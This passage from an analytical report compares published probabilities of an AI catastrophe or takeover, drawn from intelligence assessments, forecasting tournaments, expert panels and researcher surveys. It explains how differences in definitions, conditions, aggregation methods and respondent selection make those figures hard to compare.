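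Most of the chapter treats AI as a tool, and the danger it describes is that a rival will have a better one. The agencies also mentioned that the technology itself could be dangerous. They wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that careful engineering must reduce the risk of AI autonomy before armed forces and intelligence services deploy such systems widely. They did not describe how people might lose control, how likely that was or how much harm would follow.

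The agencies usually express likelihood in words. They wrote that China "probably" will keep trying to create the conditions for unification with Taiwan without a war, and that cyber attackers "almost certainly" will continue. The AI section has no such words. The sentence about keeping control is a recommendation, so readers can't translate it into even a rough probability.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, went slightly further when she presented the assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which treats the machines themselves as the threat rather than a foreign government's use of them. She also said that AI would likely accelerate cyber threats, and gave the example of attackers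 who used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments and health services. The written assessment's section on cyber threats does not mention AI. She told the senators that she was giving the agencies' views and not her own, so her statement is useful evidence of what they think, but it contains no probability either.

Press coverage could suggest more concern about AI than the assessment expressed. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) fairly called AI a major subtheme, but the agencies did not include it among their top concerns for the American homeland, which were organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI's position in the document also doesn't show how likely the agencies considered the threat, since Gabbard explained that they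 had followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy.

The one-year focus only partly explains the agencies' silence about an AI catastrophe. They looked further ahead when they had something to count, projecting that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Analysts can observe missile programmes and estimate production, but they have no comparable way to estimate how close developers are to building an AI system that escapes control.

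### What to conclude from a missing number

Willis and colleagues gave no overall probability for a severe pandemic, but British officials rate an unknown-pathogen pandemic at 5–25% over five years and give it the highest impact score. A missing estimate in the American study therefore doesn't imply a low probability, either for pandemics or for AI.

The researchers made this point in a footnote about their confidence ratings: "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability." They meant that new evidence could easily change their understanding in either direction. Anyone who copies the results into a spreadsheet can lose this distinction by accident. The supereruption would have a probability of 0.2% over 30 years and AI would have an empty cell, which the software might count as zero or place last when sorting by probability.

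The lack of a numerical estimate can still affect what a government does. Willis and colleagues recommended that countries develop plans and strategies for catastrophic risks when adequate evidence supports the assessments, and do more research where uncertainty remains. In their list of possible measures, they suggested stockpiles of food and medicine for responding to and recovering from a nuclear war, whereas for an AI catastrophe they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. They still listed options for reducing the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, including a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist.

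The lack of a probability in the 2026 assessment also doesn't mean that officials privately hold a high estimate. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which also prepares the annual assessment, described existential risks in general as "low-probability, high-impact events" in a long-range report that Willis and colleagues quoted. The council was not rating AI and gave no figure, but this description is closer to an official view of the odds than anything in the 2026 assessment.

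An accurate comparison with the forecasts would list the RAND study as "not estimated", with a note that the researchers found no compelling evidence for a takeover within 30 years. It would list the 2026 threat assessment as "not assessed", because the agencies did not address the probability of an AI catastrophe.

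## Reading forecasts from tournaments and expert panels

Willis and colleagues doubted that any source could give a credible probability for a danger as new as an AI catastrophe. Forecasters have given probabilities anyway, and these differ so widely that a reader could find one to support almost any view. Before comparing them, a reader needs to check what condition each forecast assumes, what event it covers, its deadline and who made it.

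### Four things to check

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He named an event and a deadline, so his estimate is clearer than most public remarks about "doom". But it is one person's view, and "above 10%" has no upper limit. Such a forecast is also hard to check, as the columnist Tim Harford explains in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, made vague predictions testable by tying each to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Waiting doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast, and a safe decade would not show that 10% was too high.

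Two groups forecasting an AI catastrophe can mean very different events. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The MIT researchers counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The institute required the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. A collapse of privacy that killed nobody could meet the MIT definition, so the two results may conflict much less than they seem to.

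The event a forecast refers to can also change as people repeat the forecast. Dario Amodei's remark, quoted earlier, was about AI going "really quite catastrophically wrong". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) credits him with a 25% estimate of human extinction within the next few decades. It links to a 2025 Axios article about his "p(doom)", slang for the probability of doom, which need not mean extinction.

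A forecast's conditions are even easier to overlook. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did, and the median answer was 2050. The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out that assumption. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40%, or 0.8 × 0.5.

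The organisers have made a similar mistake. A critic pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the organisers asked experts what share of the panel would describe AI progress as rapid in 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be 90% sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, because experts judge the same events differently. The organisers corrected their wording but maintained that the problem did not affect their main findings.

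### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. They debated in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasons as well as their probabilities. The organisers offered money for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy because they wanted the two groups to try to change each other's minds.

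Participants spent far longer on the questions than people usually spend on a survey. One of them recalled, in a comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, that one initial forecast about a pandemic had taken about 90 minutes.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until the end of the century, which made accuracy harder to reward. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the forecaster's score. For example, a superforecaster might have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, but predicted that superforecasters would say 2% and AI experts 12%. She would have scored very well because the medians were 2.13% and 12%, even though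 her own estimate was far from both.

The method assumes that people who can predict others' answers also tend to understand the question well. Hadshar reports evidence that high scorers are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true over decades. Forecasters can also score well because they know the other participants. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well.

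### What the participants forecast

The table gives the median forecasts for an AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dead within five years) and for extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left).

| Event | Group | Number of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
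| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The figures are cumulative, so the experts' 12% by 2100 includes their 5% by 2050. Both groups expected most of the risk to come after 2050. Only about 3% of the experts' estimated risk through 2100 fell before 2030, compared with less than 0.5% of the superforecasters'.

The two groups also disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', compared with less than six times for a catastrophe by 2100.

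Both groups thought extinction was much less likely than catastrophe. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests that superforecasters thought about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, and experts about one in four. This is only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people. Participants who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching millions of people in remote places.

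Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the tournament, said in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that they had split existential catastrophe into separate questions about extinction and mass death. Neither question covers a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control to AI. A forecaster who thought that outcome likely could still have given low answers to both.

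Governments rank risks against each other, so it helps to compare forecasts for AI with those for other hazards. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030, 50 times their figure for AI. For 2100, their figures were 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, but they thought AI more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. In 2022, a planner who relied on these forecasts would have ranked AI far below nuclear war when looking only a few years ahead, but above it if mainly concerned with extinction this century.

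The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at 9%, and the median domain expert put it at 20%. For extinction, their estimates were 1% and 6%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

Participants treated AI as a priority even when they gave it a low probability. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The one exception was a question about how to divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters answered it by putting nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought AI underfunded at the time, even though they believed nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

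The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the 16 superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the five AI experts gave a median of 3%, a quarter of the median for all the AI experts. If reciprocal scores do identify better long-range forecasters, this is a reason to prefer lower estimates. But the median of five people depends heavily on which five are included, and the scoring favours participants who know what superforecasters think.

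### Why few people changed their minds

The organisers found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money on offer for persuading others.

The arguments the teams recorded help explain why. One main dispute was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Sceptics said that developers might need new breakthroughs and that past forecasts of advanced AI had been poor. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected. The other main dispute was how AI could kill so many people. Worried participants named biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and some argued that AI would need to succeed only once. Sceptics answered that people would defend themselves and that AI could strengthen security as well as weaken it. Most of these questions could not be settled by October 2022, so a participant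 could listen carefully and still reasonably keep the same view.

The organisers later asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed society as deeply. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. The comparison is approximate, because the later survey used a slightly different question about extinction and only about 20 experts answered it.

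People who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk. This suggests that people disagreed partly about how fragile civilisation is in general, and a debate about AI alone would be unlikely to change their views on that.

Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the organisers' announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then the commenter had forgotten most of the details. Another doubted that written comments posted at different times could deal with such a complicated subject, and had wanted to set up calls.

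The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These figures are further apart than the tournament's medians because the researchers chose people who disagreed. They show how widely views can differ, but they are weak evidence of what the typical expert or superforecaster thinks.

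### The 2026 panel

The institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The researchers found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

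In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, defined almost exactly as in the tournament. This time it also asked experts to assume either slow AI progress by 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the experts' answers under each assumption. The superforecasters' figures come from the Greek news site insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026.

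| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, with no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The row with no assumption gives the experts' overall estimate for the century. The 10% applies only if a particular assumption holds, and quoting it alone would make their overall estimate look twice as high as it is.

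The same answers can also produce different headlines. The institute reported that rapid progress would raise the risk about fivefold compared with slow progress. Bloomberg reported that it would roughly double the risk for both groups, compared with forecasts that made no assumption about the pace of progress. Doubling would put the superforecasters' estimate at a little under 5% by 2100. Both descriptions are rough. The experts' estimate of the risk by 2030, for example, is more than 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

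It is tempting to work backwards from the table to the chance of rapid progress. If *w* is that chance, and slow progress is the only alternative, then

overall risk = *w* × (risk if rapid) + (1 − *w*) × (risk if slow).

In the 2050 column, 2% = *w* × 5% + (1 − *w*) × 1%, so *w*, the implied probability of rapid progress by 2030, is 25%. The 2100 column gives 37.5%. Both columns refer to progress by 2030, so one person with consistent beliefs would get the same *w* from each. The two values differ because medians don't combine the way one person's beliefs do, and because progress could fall between slow and rapid. In both columns, the experts' overall forecast is closer to their slow-progress figure than to their rapid-progress one.

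The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, while the superforecasters' rose slightly from 2.13% to 2.4%. The gap between them therefore shrank from almost sixfold to about twofold. But the two expert groups were made up of different people. The 2022 tournament's figure came from 30 AI specialists, whereas the 2026 panel includes economists and policy researchers, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried. The comparison does show that the expert figure depends heavily on whom the organisers count as an expert.

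The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 changed most. It rose tenfold between 2022 and 2026, to 0.1%, although the time left before the deadline had almost halved. But the two groups of superforecasters may not have had the same members, and 0.1% is still only one chance in a thousand.

The institute also asked the panel about catastrophes from any cause. With no assumption about progress, the experts put the risk at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so AI accounted for roughly half of the total. Under rapid progress, they put the risk by 2100 at 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. The researchers also calculated AI's share of the risk for each expert. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming part of every route to disaster. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were still substantial on their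 own.

### Forecasts of a smaller disaster

In the same round, the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about the death of a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was more likely to cause serious harm on a smaller scale.

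Both groups then estimated when such an event would come if it does happen, giving a 50% chance by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by each group's probability that it happens at all gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031 for the experts, and 35% and 18% for the superforecasters. These periods are much closer to those that emergency planners use, and 50 deaths is roughly the size of a mid-scale emergency in the British register.

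Because the question's criteria are joined by "or", a cyber attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure and from cyber attacks, followed by military systems that use AI. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

Smaller events are also easier to check, because people can observe them as they happen. Harford argues that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses. But the connection is uncertain. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings, pushing governments to protect the public before anything killed 10% of humanity, in which case a bad accident could reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

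The panel's question about government action shows how much a strict definition can matter. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Most people would probably call this a government restricting AI, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had predicted no qualifying restriction by June would still have been right.

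### Forecasts made by AI systems

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which four AI models forecast many of the same events. On 10 September their median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than twice the expert panel's.

The models' estimates for 2050 also differed from each other, with Anthropic's Opus 5 giving 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. The dashboard is weak as independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing and may partly reproduce published estimates. The best reason to take their forecasts seriously is their record on short-range questions.

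The dashboard's figures also change over time, so anyone quoting them should give the date. In October, Harford reported its estimate for 2050 as less than 5%, down from 6% the month before.

### A higher estimate from a small group

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group with a strong reputation from forecasting competitions. On 22 October 2024, it published a 10% estimate that AI would cause more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten (Samotsvety, 2024). People sometimes cite this estimate as evidence that skilled forecasters can be much more worried about AI than the tournament's superforecasters.

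Six members answered, giving probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them by converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the six odds together and taking the sixth root. This gives odds of about 0.108, or a probability of 9.7%, which the group rounded to 10%. The median answer is 13% and the ordinary average is 17%. The method of combining the answers therefore changes the headline figure a good deal, but far less than the choice of forecaster does, since the highest answer is 40 times the lowest. One forecaster said their own estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%.

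Another member reached a high figure by starting with a 40% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within ten years. This forecaster put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not, which gives a total of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. The total covers wars fought with AI as well as misuse and AI takeovers, so it includes disasters in which no system escapes human control.

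For these reasons, the 10% does not contradict the panel's figures. A million deaths is less than a thousandth of the population, and the panel asked about the death of more than a tenth. Samotsvety's categories also overlap. If someone used a biological weapon invented by AI during a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and the war, so adding the categories would count the same deaths several times.

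The group's ranking may be more useful than its percentage. War had the highest probability at 23%, followed by natural pandemics at 22%, "the unexpected" at 21%, a third world war at 12%, and then AI. Even these relatively worried forecasters thought that war and natural pandemics were more likely than AI to kill a million people in a year by 2034. But they gave AI more than four times the probability of biological weapons (2.2%), and the British register scores a biological attack but not an AI disaster.

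## Checking who was surveyed and how the question was asked

Forecasters in a tournament all answer the same question. Separate surveys are harder to compare because each research team chooses its own respondents and wording. Three recent surveys of people who know about AI all produced figures of 10% or more, but those figures don't all measure the same danger.

| | AI researchers | AI-safety leaders | Expert panel |
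|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | February 2026 | Late 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,580 authors of AI papers | 59 people attending a summit | 272 experts from around the world |
| Event | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, because of AI | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | More than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable harm to society, for each of 24 AI risks |
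| Deadline | None in the main version | 2100 | 2030 |
| Result | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Median 25%, mean 34% | Mean above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 5% median quoted earlier comes from the 2023 survey. For the fourth survey, the group emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, belonging to people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It did not publish the results until September 2026. About 10% of those invited replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

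The main question, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, was the same as in 2023. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. Across all versions of the question in the fourth round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. In the published paper on the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% had given at least 10%, depending on the wording.

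Researchers also disagree widely with each other. In the fourth round, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concluded from these figures that the field cannot agree on anything.

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explained the questions and answered her critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One asks about AI advances in general, another about people's inability to control AI, and the third about AI advances within the next 100 years. Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet in 2023 the median was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two. Different people answered each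 version, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Naming a specific cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to picture.

Wording has an even larger effect on dates. Respondents in the fourth round gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the team asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. In the 2023 round, the same change of wording moved the date by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap also affects estimates of catastrophe before 2100, because someone who expects such machines in 2042 has decades more possible danger to consider than someone who expects them in 2098.

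Newspapers often drop the second half of the extinction question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted that many headlines in January 2024 announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, but she suspects it was a small part because some described other outcomes in their written comments. A question that combines the two outcomes gives a higher figure than a question about extinction alone would.

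### The survey of AI-safety leaders

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the world's most important problems. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25%, the range was 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

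The question did not mention AI, so respondents could also count engineered pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Most attendees probably had AI mainly in mind, but the 25% is not an estimate of AI risk alone.

Attendees also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this would not necessarily make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if almost no human values survived. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

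The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserved attention. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to work on preventing it, let alone lead the field. The survey is therefore good evidence of what this community believes, but poor evidence of how worried a neutral person would be after studying the same arguments.

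### The Delphi study

The figure of 18 AI risks above 10% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. In late 2025 the team ran three rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Reading other people's reasons helps resolve disagreements that arise only because experts have understood a definition differently. It can also bring a group to agreement too early, although anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to famous colleagues.

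For each of the 24 risks, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. The financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm was the $100 billion mentioned earlier, so the paper's summary of the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

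The experts estimated these probabilities for two futures. In the first, companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In that future, 18 of the risks passed a 10% probability of catastrophe. The most severe was "dangerous capabilities", with an average probability of 21.5%. It covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, hack or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the system itself. Competition between developers or states, which could lead them to release unsafe systems, averaged 16.6%.

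In the second future, where organisations make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

These numbers are much higher than the forecasts of a global catastrophe mainly because the threshold is $100 billion, about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. Two of the five risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm and unemployment, which most readers don't picture when they read "AI catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute's question about a smaller disaster also counted a $100 billion loss, and its experts' answers implied about a 16% chance by 2031. The two groups of experts may therefore roughly agree about the next five years, even though only one team of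 researchers called the event catastrophic.

Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts focused on financial losses because these are easy to quantify. They also note that the thresholds may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

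Other features of the study raise its figures. The researchers reported means, and in the AI Impacts surveys the means were well above the medians. An expert who is unsure about a risk may assign a few percentage points to every severity level, including the highest, so that even a mild risk gets a noticeable chance of catastrophe. That could partly explain why none of the 24 fell to 5% or below.

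Assuming that nobody takes new action also makes the first set of figures higher than an ordinary forecast, which allows for governments responding. One reader of Hanania's article suggested that some optimists expect governments to restrict AI, in which case their optimism is no argument against restricting it. A forecaster who gives 2% because she expects strict laws may be as worried about unregulated AI as someone who gives 10%.

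The 18 risks also can't be added up or treated as independent, because they overlap heavily, as Samotsvety's categories did. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The panel's averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the result as a single 10% chance. The article included the $100 billion definition, but under a headline about the end of humanity.

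### Questions about worry instead of probability

The same researchers can look calmer or more alarmed when a survey asks how concerned they are instead of how likely an outcome is. In the fourth AI Impacts round, 83% of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Half of the respondents also put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, but someone who read only the answers about concern would conclude that researchers see a takeover as a secondary issue.

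AI researchers appear even less worried when they answer an open question. Portfolio describes another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible because people often worry most about harms that are already happening, and can do so even if they see a 10% chance of something terrible.

Asking whether a danger is plausible has the opposite effect. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But a person can find something plausible and still give it a 1% chance, so the 64% can't be compared with the other figures. Nearly half of the researchers expected AI to be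 good for humanity in the long run.

### Who chooses to answer

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it, and for AI risk this usually pushes estimates up. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, for example, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference largely to self-selection, although the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

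The same caution applies to collections of interviews. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of these companies, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledged that safety teams were over-represented and that most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something to say. The interviews are evidence that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many are.

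Selection may also have affected the 2022 tournament. According to the organisers' report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics suspect that this raised the experts' estimates, because the movement takes extinction risks unusually seriously. The 42% figure covers all the experts, including specialists in biology and nuclear weapons, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower. Some experts may have absorbed the movement's views at meetups, while others may have become worried by studying AI risk and then looked for company. If most followed the second route, their attendance doesn't make their estimates less reliable.

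AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find in the chosen venues instead of relying on volunteers or personal contacts, so it faces a different version of this criticism. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that only 15% had responded to the 2023 round and that unconcerned researchers might never have opened the survey.

Grace replied that a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this size. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys led her to expect about 10% when the invitation list is longer than 20,000. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction, and the team paid respondents to attract people with no interest in the subject. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many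 could have been AI-safety specialists.

Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Concern about extinction can hardly have drawn them to the survey, so the headline figure does not depend on people who were already worried. But the match could also mean that 5% is partly a conventional answer for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so more thought did not remove the concern.

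She also worked out a worst case for dropout. About 5% of those who started the survey did not finish, and a similar share of the rest skipped the last extinction question. If all the missing people had been the least worried, the true median for that question would be the answer now at the 45th percentile instead of the 50th. That answer is still 5%, so dropout cannot explain the result.

Non-response bias is harder to rule out, because most of the researchers contacted did not respond and nobody knows what they think. In the fourth round, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, which is odds of 51 to 49. Suppose researchers who held this view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. The odds among all researchers would then be half as large, which makes their true share about 34%. If they were five times as likely to respond, it would be about 17%. The median would fall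 in both cases, but a large minority of the field would still put the chance at 10% or more. Even if every non-respondent were completely unworried, about 760 published AI researchers would still have given that answer.

Grace's checks used the 2023 answers. The response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%, so nonresponse bias could now be larger.

Some groups are under-represented, which could make the figures too low. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. The team also believes the fourth round under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample. These people know most about the newest systems. It is unclear whether they are more worried than academics, since the insiders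 who speak publicly are not a random sample and their employers have commercial reasons to attract optimists.

### What respondents saw before they answered

An anchor is a number that people see before making an estimate and that pulls their answer towards it. The 2022 tournament's organisers gave participants background material with seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One critic argued that the experts had been reluctant to move far from 5%, since their median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. But the superforecasters saw the same list, and their median was 0.38%. Either they resisted the anchor better, or it had little effect on anyone.

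An anchor can also lower estimates. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, thought others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimate of 10% as the most alarmist position available and had not wanted to exceed it. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the list could have pulled worried participants down as well as sceptical participants up, which would make the group look more united than it was. The list could have raised or lowered the median.

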